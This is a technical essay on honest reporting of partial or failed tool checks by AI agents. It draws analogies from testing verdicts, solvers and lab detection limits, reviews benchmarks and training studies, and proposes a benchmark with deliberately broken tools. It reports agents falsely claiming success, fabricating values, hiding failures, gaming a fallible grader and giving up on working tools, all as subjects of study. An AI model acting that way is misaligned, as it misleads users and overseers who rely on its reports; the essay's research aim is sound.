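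The researchers' own breakdown of the four cases is less damning. In two, the code was in a different file from the one the agent had named. In the third, it was in a folder the search did not cover. In the fourth, the code was present after all, and the researchers could not reproduce their negative result. So the code existed in all four cases, and at least two of the negative results came from problems with the re-check. The search also couldn't show whether any of the ten fixes worked, because the researchers did not run the code.

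Lei and Lei could have caught the uncovered folder with a known-answer test, by first searching for a line they knew was in each file.

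## How to report a check that was only partly done

A developer asks an agent to look for passwords and access keys in a folder of 40 files before publishing it. The scanner reads 25 files, finds nothing, then runs out of memory on the 26th and crashes. The agent has no time left to run it again, so it has to report a partial verification, a check that reached only some of its scope. It could write:

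> I scanned the folder and found no passwords or access keys.

This is an overclaim, because the developer will take "the folder" to mean all 40 files. Agents made claims of this kind in 52.8% of the incomplete reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied. A more timid agent might write:

> I ran an automated scan and did not notice any obvious problems. It may have missed some issues, so I recommend a manual review before publication.

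Nothing here is false, but the agent could have sent the same message after a complete scan. The developer doesn't learn that the scanner crashed or which files still need checking. A good report is more specific:

> The check is incomplete. According to its log, the scanner (version 8.2, default settings) finished scanning 25 of the 40 files, and it found no passwords or access keys in them. It then ran out of memory on ledger_import.py, so that file and 14 others, all listed below, remain unchecked. Before the scan, I planted two fake keys in a copy of one file, and the scanner found both. I recommend not publishing the folder until someone has checked the other 15 files. Scanning them one at a time may avoid the crash, but I have not tried it.

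| Part of the report | In this example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent had to check | 40 files | The developer assumes that 25 files are the whole folder |
| What it reached | 25 files | The developer treats the other 15 as clean |
| The instrument | The scanner's version and settings | Nobody can repeat the check |
| Evidence that it worked | It found both fake keys | The developer trusts an empty list from a dead scanner |
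| The result | No passwords or keys in the 25 files | The developer throws away a useful partial result |
| What remains open | 15 named files | Somebody repeats the whole check, or nobody finishes it |

The agent has to count the 40 files itself, because a scanner that lists only the files it has read would appear to have covered 25 out of 25. The agent also needs the log. Some programs write their findings only at the end of a run, so a crash could leave an empty list even if the scanner had already found a key.

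The 15 unread files make a large difference to the risk. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one file contains a key, that the key is equally likely to be in any of the 40 files, and that the scanner detects 95% of keys in the files it reads. If there is a key, the chance that the scan finds nothing is 25/40 × 0.05 + 15/40, or 41%. A clean result from the partial scan lowers the chance of a key only from 30% to 15%, while a clean result from a complete scan would lower it to 2%. If there is a key despite the partial scan's clean result, there is a 92% chance that it is in an unread file.

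### Verdicts that separate a bad result from a bad test

The scan didn't find a key, so it would be misleading to say that the folder failed, but the folder didn't pass either. TTCN-3, a language for writing tests of communications equipment and other systems, has five verdicts: none, pass, inconclusive, fail and error (ETSI, 2021).

Test writers can set any of these except "error", which only the test system sets when something goes wrong in running the test. For example, if a test exceeds its time limit, the system stops it and returns "error", so nobody mistakes the timeout for a defect in the equipment.

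A test may have several components running at once, each with its own verdict. The system keeps the most serious verdict, ranked from least to most serious as none, pass, inconclusive, fail. An "error" overrides them all. One inconclusive component therefore stops the whole test from passing.

A component that finishes without setting a verdict doesn't have this effect. Its verdict is "none", and "pass" combined with "none" is still "pass". If a developer checked each of the 40 files in a separate component, and 15 components ended without doing anything while the other 25 passed, the combined verdict would be "pass". Similarly, pytest can pass a project after missing one of its test files. A report should therefore state how much was checked alongside the verdict.

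Combining verdicts also hides detail. If the scanner had found a key in the third file before it crashed, the overall verdict could be "error", although the developer would most need to know about the key. TTCN-3 logs each component's own verdict, with a reason if the test's author supplied one. An agent should likewise report anything it found before a check broke down. A partial scan can prove that a folder contains a key, but not that it contains none.

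Logic solvers have a separate answer for questions they cannot settle. An engineer can describe a program as a set of logical statements, add the statement that it crashes, and use a solver to check whether all of them can be true together. According to *SMT Solver Outputs* in its documentation, the solver cvc5 returns "sat" if they can, "unsat" if they cannot, and "unknown" if it cannot solve the problem. An engineer who read "unknown" as "unsat" would declare the program safe even though the solver had not determined whether it can crash.

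The engineer can also ask why the solver returned "unknown". The possible reasons in cvc5's *UnknownExplanation* include a time limit, a memory limit, an unsupported feature and a method that cannot decide every problem of that kind. More time may help after a timeout but won't help with an unsupported feature. Likewise, the agent should tell the developer that its scanner ran out of memory, not just that the scan stopped, so the developer can choose the right fix.

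The solver can also back up its definite answers. After "sat" it can supply values that make the statements true, and after "unsat" a proof that another program can check. An agent's fake keys are much weaker evidence than a proof, but they also give the reader a reason to believe a negative finding.

### Why "not detected" does not mean zero

Chemists have a related problem with small amounts. Suppose a laboratory tests well water for arsenic with an instrument that cannot reliably measure less than 5 micrograms per litre. If a sample falls below this detection limit, the laboratory reports "less than 5". As *Laboratory Detection Limits, Nondetects, and Data Analysis* explains, the concentration is too low to measure reliably, but not necessarily zero.

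Say that four wells give readings of 12, 8, less than 5 and less than 5. The true average lies somewhere between 5.0 and 7.5. Someone who needs a single number might be tempted to tidy up the data first:

| Treatment of the two low readings | Average |
|---|---|
| Replace them with zero | 5.0 |
| Replace them with half the limit | 6.25 |
| Replace them with the limit | 7.5 |
| Delete them | 10.0 |

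Deleting the low readings gives an impossible average. Replacing them gives a possible average, but its value is determined by the replacement chosen. Replacement can also create a false trend. If clean wells are recorded at half the laboratory's limit, and better equipment lowers that limit from 10 to 2, a clean well's recorded value falls from 5 to 1 although the water hasn't changed.

Helsel's US Geological Survey memo, *Recommended Techniques for Interpretation of Censored Data*, advises against deleting censored readings or replacing them with arbitrary values before calculating statistics. *Fabricating data* (2006) calls the usual substitution a "fabrication of values", which can hide real differences and produce false ones.

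An agent that reports an empty list as "this folder contains 0 keys" is doing the same thing as reporting a measurement of "less than 5" as 0. "The scanner found no keys in the formats it recognises" is closer to "less than 5", because it limits the result to what the scanner can detect.

The agent knows nothing about the 15 unread files, because the scanner never opened them. They are more like bottles that broke on the way to the laboratory than like the low samples, which the laboratory measured and found to contain less than 5 micrograms per litre. A report should therefore never put "not found" and "not checked" under one heading.

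### Keeping unreadable cases in the count

Medical researchers have to decide what to do with scans that nobody can interpret. Item 15 of *STARD 2015*, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, covers how researchers handled indeterminate results. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* reviewed 114 articles published in the journal *European Radiology* in 2015 and 2019, and fewer than one in five included this information.

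Leaving out unreadable results can make a test look much better than it is. Suppose doctors scan 100 sick patients, and 80 scans are positive, 5 are negative and 15 are unreadable. Without the unreadable scans, the sensitivity is 80/85, or 94%. But the scans found the disease in only 80 of the 100 sick patients.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends giving indeterminate results their own row in the table. To avoid overstating accuracy, it also recommends a deliberately harsh rule that counts every unreadable scan as wrong, as a miss if the patient is sick and a false alarm if the patient is healthy.

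"All the scanned files were clean" has the same flaw as the 94% figure. It is true, but it leaves the 15 unread files out of the denominator. A file that crashes a scanner may also be unusually large or oddly formatted, so the agent shouldn't assume it is as safe as the 25 the scanner could read.

### Proofs that hold up to a limit

A limited check can still support a strong claim if the claim states the limit. CBMC, a program that searches other programs for bugs, examines their behaviour only up to a set number of steps. If a user sets a limit of five passes through a loop, CBMC analyses five copies of the loop's code in place of the loop, so it can miss a bug that appears on the sixth pass.

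CProver's *Understanding Loop Unwinding*, from CBMC's manual, describes an optional safeguard. After the fifth copy of a loop's body, CBMC adds a statement that the loop has finished and tries to prove it. If it succeeds, five passes were enough for that loop. If it doesn't, the user can claim only that CBMC found no bug within five passes. CBMC can therefore test whether it covered every pass of the loop, while the crashed secret scanner could not test its own coverage.

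Sometimes the limit is permanent. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, through which test programs feed data to the libraries, and apply to inputs under 64 MB in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

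The result is much stronger than a set of passing tests because it covers every input below the stated size. But it has limits, so "Claude proved that 123 libraries cannot crash" would be an overclaim.

### Four required fields

Agents don't reliably write reports like this without help. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, tested whether a required format would improve the reports. Their benchmark, FTA, has 100 tasks, each with a user's request and the record of a tool call that has already failed. The tasks cover five problems, with twenty tasks for each: a page that would not load, a missing attachment, a program that failed to run, a denied permission, and out-of-date data. The agent only has to write its reply, so its skill at choosing tools or recovering from errors doesn't affect the score.

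The researchers tried three sets of instructions on six models:

- The default asked for an accurate and helpful answer.
- The transparency instruction also prohibited unsupported claims and told the agent to disclose the limitation and suggest a next step.
- The "evidence contract" required four fields, headed status, evidence, limitation and next action.

Each model answered every task twice under each set, producing 3,600 responses. Human graders checked the responses for fabricated details and for false success, meaning an unsupported claim that the agent had completed or verified something. They also judged whether the responses were useful, because an agent could avoid every false claim by refusing to help.

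| | Default | Transparency instruction | Four fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Fabricated detail | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful response | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The transparency instruction cut the false success rate from 34% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nemotron Super 3. With the four fields, no model's rate exceeded 2%.

The default figure of 22.8% is a poor guide to ordinary requests. Each type of failure came with five kinds of prompt, one neutral and four that put pressure on the agent. In the first three models tested, the false-success rate was 85.0% on forced-choice tasks, which pressed the agent to pick an answer. It was near zero when the prompt was neutral, stressed urgency or mentioned an expected answer. Forced-choice tasks made up a fifth of the total, so they contributed 17 percentage points of these models'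 overall rate of 28.5%. Nearly all the rest came from tasks in which the user wanted the failure concealed.

The four fields may therefore have helped mainly by giving the agent a place to report a failure, which the user's request didn't provide. Guo and colleagues saw something similar when they removed strict answer formats. But the FTA experiment changed the wording, rules and layout together, so it can't show which of them mattered. The tasks also differed between prompts, so the wording of the request may not fully explain the 85.0%.

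FTA has no tasks in which the tool worked, so an agent that always reported a failure would never make a false claim of success on it, but would be useless in practice. FTA also doesn't report independent grading of the same responses by a second person, and the graders could recognise the four-field answers by their format. Since every task was completely blocked, the benchmark doesn't show how well the fields work for a scan that stopped after 25 of 40 files.

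### One line that names the failure

Sethi and colleagues got a similar improvement from a single line. Their benchmark has 1,024 questions about fictional company records, and the tool never returns a usable answer. The main results cover the 688 questions that the tool should have been able to answer. A response counted as dishonest if it presented a value the tool's reply could not support or gave a false reason for withholding one. The rates below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt typical of a deployed product.

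| Failure | What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | An error status | 0.0% |
| Timeout | An error status | 0.0% |
| Truncated | A reply cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Empty | No data | 8.1% |
| Wrong structure | A reply without the needed field | 14.0% |
| Stale | Outdated or expired data | 18.6% |
| Corrupted | Unreadable characters in place of the value | 23.3% |
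| Redacted | A placeholder in place of the value | 45.3% |

The model did worst when a placeholder or garbled text appeared where the answer should have been. It often reported that text as if it were the value.

The researchers then required the model to begin its answer with "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". They told it to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value, and gave examples such as an empty result or unreadable text. The dishonesty rate fell from 14.10% (97 responses) to 0.87% (6 responses). When they told the model to verify the result but gave it no failure label, the rate was 6.54%. When they replaced the original instruction to rely on the tool's value with a verification instruction, the rate was 4.51%.

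Sethi and colleagues conclude that the line works because it gives the model an approved alternative to answering. None of the nine agent frameworks they audited included instructions for what to do when a tool failed. Their explanation is plausible, but the list of examples may also have helped. It includes the problems behind six of the eight failure types in the benchmark, so the model had nearly been told what to look for.

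Adding the line to three existing frameworks also reduced dishonesty, though less completely. With CrewAI's prompt, for example, the rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09%.

Ordinary software can read the line and stop a failed lookup from going any further. More than 99% of the responses marked FAILED were honest, while nearly half of those that left out the line contained a fabrication, so a missing line is itself a warning. Some responses that were correctly marked FAILED still gave a false reason for the failure, so the label doesn't guarantee that the text below it is true.

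As in FTA, the tool failed every time, so the study can't show how often a model would write FAILED after a good result. The main experiments used only one model. A larger model from the same family graded the responses, and the researchers validated its grades on only 30 examples. The line also has no option for a partial result. If an agent must choose between OK and FAILED after scanning 25 of 40 files, either answer will mislead someone, so a check with measurable coverage needs a third label such as PARTIAL.

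### Gaps that a required field does not reveal

Giving an agent a place to report problems doesn't ensure that the agent uses it. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave 100 records of unfinished work to GPT-5.6 Sol. In each record, an agent had received the results of a narrow query and then sent a broader one, which the tool accepted but never returned results for. The user then asked a question that only the broader query could answer. A truthful agent would reply that the answer was not available yet.

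In one version, the model had to follow its answer with a structured record that included a section for open items, where it could list them or declare that there were none. It declared that there were none in 71 of 100 cases, and in 70 in a second run. The section had some effect, since the record mentioned the missing data in 29 cases, compared with 5 for a much shorter record that listed only findings. But in the second run, where Rocchia also examined the answers, the record never mentioned the gap unless the answer did too.

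The model could apparently detect missing data. When Rocchia asked directly whether any tool call had left data missing, it answered yes for all 110 records he tried. He didn't ask this about complete records, so some of those answers could reflect a tendency to answer yes. Still, the contrast suggests that a specific question ("Did every query return?") works better than a blank space for reporting problems. Sethi and colleagues use their line to ask a question of this kind, while Rocchia's instructions did not mention missing data.

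Reporting questions don't help if the agent can't tell that results are missing. When Jeffries's archive tool returned "Found 20 document(s)" for a year with 4,772, an agent could have filled in every field honestly and still misled the user, giving the status as "OK", the evidence as 20 documents and the limitation as "none". This was common, because the archive had 90 years with more documents than one search could return.

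The truncated replies in Sethi and colleagues' benchmark were easier because they stopped before the requested value, so its absence was detectable. Reporting formats help an agent state what it can detect, but they don't supply missing information. For the same reason, Kraishan's instruction to check every result did not help agents notice plausible wrong values, and Kaynar and colleagues' instruction to be honest did not reduce fabrication from partial data.

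The tool needs to give the total number of items as well as the number shown. After Jeffries repaired the wording, the output began "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents", which an agent can copy into its report. If a tool gives no total, the agent can look for one elsewhere or write "total unknown". A required field for the expected and actual number of items might prompt agents to do this, but none of these studies tested one.

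### When caveats do harm

If an agent adds a warning to every report, the developer will probably stop reading the warnings, just as people ignore a monitor that raises too many false alarms.

The harm a vague report does also depends on what the developer would do with a better one. In the earlier example of the folder of 40 files, suppose publishing a key causes 100 hours of work, and manually reviewing the whole folder takes 10 hours and always finds the key.

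| What the developer knows | Best action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The scan was complete | Accept the result | 2.1 hours |
| The scan missed 15 named files | Review those 15 | 4.9 hours |
| The scan was one of many, of which 10% are incomplete | Accept the result | 3.5 hours on average, but 14.8 if this one was incomplete |

With the vague message, the developer can't tell which scans are incomplete. Accepting every scan takes less time on average than reviewing every folder, but the developer then loses about 10 hours more on each incomplete scan than with a precise report. A developer who took every vague warning seriously would instead spend 10 hours reviewing folders the scanner had already covered.

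An agent can decide which caveats to include by asking whether they change what the developer should do. For example, "Fifteen files remain unchecked" belongs near the top of the report, while the agent can leave out a general statement such as "Automated tools have limitations". Lasting limits, such as the key formats a scanner recognises, can go in a standing note unless they matter to the request. If the check was complete and the scanner passed its known-answer test, two sentences may be enough.

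Asking agents for fuller reports does not necessarily make them raise false alarms. For each unfinished record, Rocchia made a matching one in which the broader query did return. Across 400 answers to these complete records, the grading model found no false claim of missing data, whether or not the prompt asked for honesty or a structured record. FTA and Sethi and colleagues tested only broken tools, so this result partly fills a gap, though it covers only one model in one kind of task.

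The same experiment also shows how caveats can replace a straight answer. When Rocchia added "Be honest in your response" to the prompt, the model failed to mention the problem in only 9 of 100 cases, down from 73. But in 83 cases it mentioned the missing data and still answered with the old figures. In at most 8 cases, it said plainly that it could not answer, and the grading in that category was unreliable.

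For the folder, the equivalent would be "No keys found, although the scan may not have covered every file." If someone copies only the first three words into a release checklist, the caveat is lost and the checklist claims more than the scan showed. It is safer to open with "The check is incomplete," because a reader who stops there still knows not to publish.

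## Training agents to recognise and admit tool failure

A required status line can make an agent's reports more honest, but only if somebody adds it to the prompt. Training could make honest reporting the default. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task many times, a grader (a program or another language model) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader often rewards false claims of success, the agent will learn to make them.

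### When a false claim pays

Suppose an agent's scanner has crashed. The agent can claim that the project is clean or admit that it could not verify this. The claim earns 1 if the grader believes it and −c if the grader catches it, which happens with probability q. The admission earns r. On average, the false claim earns

(1 − q) − qc = 1 − q(1 + c)

This is more than r whenever

q < (1 − r) / (1 + c)

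| Reward for admitting, r | Penalty if caught, c | Claiming pays if the chance of being caught is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 17.5% |

The top row describes training that gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else. The agent then gets the same reward for an honest admission as for a false claim that the grader catches, so it loses nothing by making the false claim. With r = 0.3 and c = 1, if the grader catches one false claim in five, the average reward for a false claim is still 0.6, twice the reward for an honest admission.

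In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI similarly suggests that some deception may arise because models learn to trick fallible graders when doing so earns a high reward. Adding ordinary training examples may not help. In *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) increased the number of these examples for Llama 3.1 from 1,000 to 5,000. The model completed more tasks, but it chose unsuitable tools or misused them at least as often. The researchers suspect that the examples included too few impossible tasks.

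A model that admits its failures may also stop doing so after further training. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) studied models that admitted failures and then went through reinforcement learning that did not reward doing so. Even models with the same earlier training could end up with different reporting habits.

### Breaking the tool on purpose

A trainer who deliberately breaks the scanner knows that any claim of a clean scan is unsupported. The grader doesn't have to work this out from the agent's account, so q can be close to 1. At q = 0.95, with r = 0.3 and c = 1, a false claim earns −0.9 on average.

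The agent will also meet tools that broke by accident. Suppose the grader catches 95% of false claims about deliberate faults but only 20% of those about accidental ones, and that honesty earns more reward on average when the chance of being caught is above 35%. If the agent can't tell the two kinds of fault apart, honesty earns more once over a fifth of the faults are deliberate. But if every deliberate fault produces the same error message, the agent can learn to admit that error and keep making false claims about others.

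The grader should compare the agent's answer with the known truth. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, two language-model judges agreed only moderately when they classified agents' behaviour (kappa 0.58), but closely when they compared answers with the truth (0.91). A grader that only checks whether the agent used its tools can miss failures. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a detector that looks for missing tool calls in work on electronic datasheets. The detector caught all the planted failures in which the researchers had withheld tools, but an agent that used its tools on the wrong document could evade it.

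The training setup can also fail. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, lists incomplete software builds among the faults that can keep the reward from reflecting the agent's behaviour. It recommends reporting a setup failure explicitly instead of giving a reward of zero. Otherwise an agent that correctly reports the broken build can get the same reward as one that wrote bad code.

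### When admitting failure pays too well

Increasing r makes honesty more attractive, but it also rewards giving up. Suppose the scanner works and the agent has a probability p of completing the check correctly. If a wrong answer costs c, trying is better than reporting a failure only when

p > (r + c) / (1 + c)

With r = 0.3 and c = 1, the agent should try if its chance of success is above 65%. If the trainer raises r to 0.8, that threshold rises to 90%. An agent with an 85% chance of success would then earn more reward by reporting that a working tool had failed.

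*TIAR* (2026) makes the same calculation for a common scheme that gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. This scheme sets the limit at 50% for every question, however hard. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats the reward for declining as an adjustable setting that controls how often the model declines.

A developer who counts only wrong answers can miss this problem. Gurram tested a program that withheld suspicious answers from agents. It reduced wrong answers, but no more than withholding the same number of answers at random would have.

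Deliberate faults also help in training, because the trainer can reward an agent for reporting a failure when the tool was broken and penalise it for doing so when the tool was working. *AgentAbstain* uses a similar safeguard in testing by pairing tasks that an agent should complete with tasks on which it should stop, and scoring both.

Training can also get stuck if the agent gives up on every attempt. Many methods score an attempt by comparing its reward with the average for other attempts at the same task. When every attempt earns the same reward, the agent can't learn anything from the comparison. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this problem, which other researchers had seen in practice and called an "abstention trap".

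### PALADIN and recovery from errors

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate good responses to tool errors, using about 50,000 examples, 80% of which contained a failure. To make a failure example, they cut off a record of tool use at the first error and had GPT-5 write what the agent should do next, such as retrying after a timeout or reporting a missing permission. The training gave extra weight to these corrective steps. When the trained agent meets an error, the system also looks up the most similar of more than 55 stored errors and applies its remedy.

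The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B. The second row is calculated from the paper's score for avoiding "hallucinated successes".

| | Original model | PALADIN without the lookup | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered from the failure | 23.75% | 61.4% | 89.68% |
| Falsely claimed success | 71.0% | 34.9% | 17.45% |

The paper's abstract gives the final recovery rate as 89.86%, apparently because two digits changed places.

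Recovering from a tool failure is different from being honest about it. In the last column, the recovery and false-success rates add up to 107%, so if they cover the same failures, at least 7% of those failures count as both. PALADIN's remedies also include stopping with an explanation, so the recovery rate mixes completed tasks with admissions of failure. The second row is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether the agent will admit that a tool is permanently broken.

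The results in both rows improved a lot, but GPT-5 wrote the training examples, simulated the tools and did the grading, so the agents may have improved partly by behaving as GPT-5 expects. Most of the errors the paper lists are also explicit, such as server errors, timeouts and rejected passwords. The lookup needs an error to match, so it can't catch a broken scanner that returns an empty list with a success status.

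### Learning when not to call a tool

Xu and colleagues trained models to recognise when a tool could not do the job. Their method, Relign, also lets the model change tools or ask the user for more information. They took 10,000 tasks, left 4,000 unchanged, replaced the tools with unsuitable ones in 3,000, and removed information that the tool needed from the other 3,000. They first trained the model to imitate suitable responses. They then trained it to prefer a correct tool call over changing tools or asking the user, and to prefer any of these over an unsuitable or invented call.

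This ranking matches the order of the rewards 1, r and −c. The unchanged tasks matter because a model trained only on impossible ones could learn to defer every time.

For Llama 3.1, the share of tool calls with such errors fell from 50.8% to 14.6%. The share of tasks completed without relying on such a call rose from 65.3% to 77.2%, so the model did not improve just by giving up. But Relign covers problems that the agent can see before it calls the tool. The researchers did not train the agent on suitable tools that break or return misleading results.

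### Rewarding admission on impossible tasks

OpenAI trained GPT-5's thinking version on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. Some coding tasks needed a network connection or hardware that the model didn't have, or were too large to finish. Other tasks had obstacles like those in OpenAI's tests, such as disabled tools, error codes and missing images.

GPT-5 was far less deceptive than o3 on similar tests, but the system card does not separate the effect of this training from other differences between the models. The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that a model should decline to answer, where GPT-5 declined 53% and o3 declined 44%.

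The tool faults OpenAI describes are also usually visible to the agent. This training can teach a model to report an error code, but may not teach it to doubt an empty list returned with a success status.

### Confessions with their own reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty without changing the reward for the main answer. After the model answers, it is asked for a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it met each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate grader scores only the confession's honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps any reward it earned by cheating and can earn more by admitting that it cheated.

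In the earlier calculation, an agent that admitted a failure gave up the chance of earning 1 for a false claim. With a confession, it keeps that chance. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that admitting to cheating is often easier than lying about it again. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests with a trick, so cheating earns more on the task. In the confession, a second lie might also fool the grader half the time, but the model can usually prove that it cheated by pointing to the trick. If the grader accepts that proof more than half the time, honesty earns more in the confession.

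OpenAI tested this with a grader that was bad at counting words. Users asked for sentences of exact lengths, and the model learned to write the required number after each sentence whether or not the sentence had that many words. The grader became worse at spotting wrong answers as training went on, but the model's confessions became more accurate. Eventually the model confessed nearly every time it had broken the instruction.

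Averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing 4.4% of the time. OpenAI's wording makes this a share of all answers, not only those where the model misbehaved. If the model misbehaved in 20% of answers, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those cases. The experiments were also small.

When a model failed to confess, the cause was usually an ambiguous instruction or a mistake it had not noticed. An agent that trusts the empty list from a broken scanner does not know that anything went wrong, so this method suits agents that noticed a failure but left it out of the report. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may not confess to things nobody thought to ask about, so a confession request could include a question about whether every tool returned usable data. Somebody has to read the confession, because the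 main answer may still contain the false claim.

### Reinforcement learning with faulty tools

Researchers have also put faulty tools into reinforcement learning to make agents more reliable. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) did this by randomly returning messages that a tool was unavailable. A small model coped with occasional errors, but at an error rate of 10% it learned more slowly and less steadily.

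*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes NoisyAgent, a method that trains agents with failed, truncated and misleading tool outputs, and with confusing users. It disturbs at most half of the attempts at each task, and adds more faults once the agent does almost as well with them as without. On retail tasks with faults, Qwen3-8B succeeded 36.4% of the time after this training, compared with 31.8% after similar training without faults. The training rewarded the agent for completing the task, so the gain does not show that its reports became more honest.

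NoisyAgent compares disturbed attempts only with each other, which would also help in training agents to be honest. Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times. In four attempts the tool works and the agent earns 1 each time. In the other four the tool is broken, and the agent makes two false claims that earn −1 each and two admissions that earn 0.3 each. If every attempt is compared with the average of all eight, 0.325, training would slightly discourage the admissions. If the broken-tool attempts are compared only with their own average, −0.35, training would encourage the admissions.

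*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) controls how the agent has to respond to a fault. In some tasks retrying can work, in others the agent has to switch tools, and in the rest no route remains, so it should stop and ask for help. Some faults produce error messages, while others give no signal, such as partial, outdated or wrong data. When faults were present, Qwen3-4B completed 20.1% of new retail tasks before training and 26.4% afterwards. It completed 40.8% when it also received notes on alternative tools and on how often recovery had worked in the past.

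The researchers gave no reward for stopping correctly, because such a reward might have encouraged agents to stop too early. They based the reward on completed tasks and correct actions, so on an impossible task, an agent that stops honestly earns the same as one that takes the same actions and then claims success. They acknowledge that their paper does not show that agents learned when to stop.

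### Real absences and broken tools side by side

None of these studies trains agents on matched cases where the same empty result sometimes comes from a working tool and sometimes from a broken one. *Bench2Robust* comes closest. It mixes working tools with both kinds of fault, but it has no separate set of tasks where the correct finding is that nothing is there.

The gap matters because one-sided training can reward a reflex. If every empty list in training comes from a dead scanner, an agent can score perfectly by always blaming the scanner. Suppose instead that half come from working scanners on clean projects, and the trainer uses these rewards:

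| Agent's report after an empty list | Scanner worked | Scanner was dead |
|---|---|---|
| "The project has no known flaws" | 1 | −1 |
| "The scanner failed" | −1 | 1 |
| "I could not verify this" | 0 | 0.3 |

An agent that always gives the first or the second report scores 0 on average, and one that always gives the third scores 0.15. If a known-answer test lowers the score by 0.1 and always shows whether the scanner works, an agent that runs the test before reporting scores 0.9. The matched cases therefore reward the agent for testing the scanner instead of guessing from its output.

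If only 2% of the empty lists came from broken scanners, an agent that always reported a clean project would earn an average reward of 0.96, and testing the scanner would no longer increase it. A trainer may need to make broken tools much more common in training than in real use, and then check that the agent doesn't report working tools as broken too often.

### Training the agent or repairing the tool

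A developer can also change the wrapper to flag failures that would otherwise go unsignalled. Sethi and colleagues propose this because, in their tests, replies with an error status led to dishonest answers at most 1.2% of the time under any prompt. They have not tested the change itself. The error replies in their tests also contained no garbled value to repeat, so adding an error flag might work less well if such a value is left in place. It is safer for the wrapper to remove an unusable payload as well as flag it.

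| Problem | What a tool repair can do | What training can do |
|---|---|---|
| The wrapper discards an error | Pass the error on | Teach the agent to test suspicious results |
| The tool ignores or misreads an unknown search term | Reject the term and list the accepted ones | Teach doubt, but not the correct term |
| The wrapper cuts off a list | Show the total and mark the cut | Teach the agent to look for a total elsewhere |
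| A search returns irrelevant passages | Predict some failures | Teach the agent to judge relevance |
| A value is wrong but plausible | Compare it with a rule or another source | Teach the agent to check important values |
| The agent sees an error and hides it | Very little | Reward the agent for admitting it |
| The agent skips files and claims to have read them | Record which files it opened | Reward accurate reports of coverage |

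Some problems require a repair to the tool itself, as the people-search service shows. In Li and colleagues' tests, 94 runs ended with no records, and the agent had tried another term in only 11 of them, without success. One agent replaced "information security" with "security" and then "cybersecurity", but the service had never shown it the accepted terms. Training could teach the agent to report that it doubts the empty result, but a list of accepted terms would let it finish the search.

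A repair helps every model that uses the tool, but each tool needs its own, and the tool or its wrapper must be able to detect the failure. Training can carry over to tools that nobody has repaired, but a new model may need it again, and the results so far are strongest for visible errors. A developer who controls the wrapper should usually start with repairs, because each one turns a failure that agents often miss into a visible error that they can already learn to report.

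## How to build a benchmark that breaks tools on purpose

If every tool in a benchmark is broken, an agent can get a perfect score for honesty by always reporting a failure. FTA has this weakness, and OverclaimBench has the opposite weakness because all its tools work. A fairer benchmark mixes broken tools with true negative results and makes the two look alike at first.

### Crossing the target with the tool

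In a hypothetical benchmark, an agent has to use a scanner to check a repository for access keys. The benchmark independently varies whether the repository contains a key and whether the scanner works.

| | Scanner works | Scanner is broken |
|---|---|---|
| No key | Empty list, and "no keys" is correct | Empty list, and "no keys" is true only by luck |
| One key | The list shows the key | Empty list, and "no keys" is false |

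To build it, a designer could:

1. Write 100 tasks with different repositories, and make one version of each with a key and one without.
2. Run both versions with a working scanner and with a broken one, for 400 runs in all.
3. Sort the agent's final reports into those that claim there are no keys, those that name a key, and those that say the agent could not verify the result.
4. Take the share of "no keys" claims when the scanner works and there is no key, and subtract the share when the scanner is broken and there is a key.

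The score uses two cells in which the agent's scan returns an empty list, but "no keys" is right in one (working scanner, no key) and always wrong in the other (broken scanner, key present). The other two cells test for different mistakes. With a working scanner and a key, the agent should report the key. With a broken scanner and no key, an agent that distrusts the scanner might report a key that doesn't exist. The designer shouldn't count every "no keys" claim in that last cell as an error, because the agent may have searched the files another way.

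| Agent | "No keys" when that is correct | "No keys" when the scanner is broken and there is a key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts every result | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Doubts every result | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Claims "no keys" at random, 70% of the time | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Always tests the scanner first | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| A more typical agent | 92% | 61% | 31 |

With 100 tasks per cell, the 95% margin of error for the last agent is

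1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08/100 + 0.61 × 0.39/100) = 0.11

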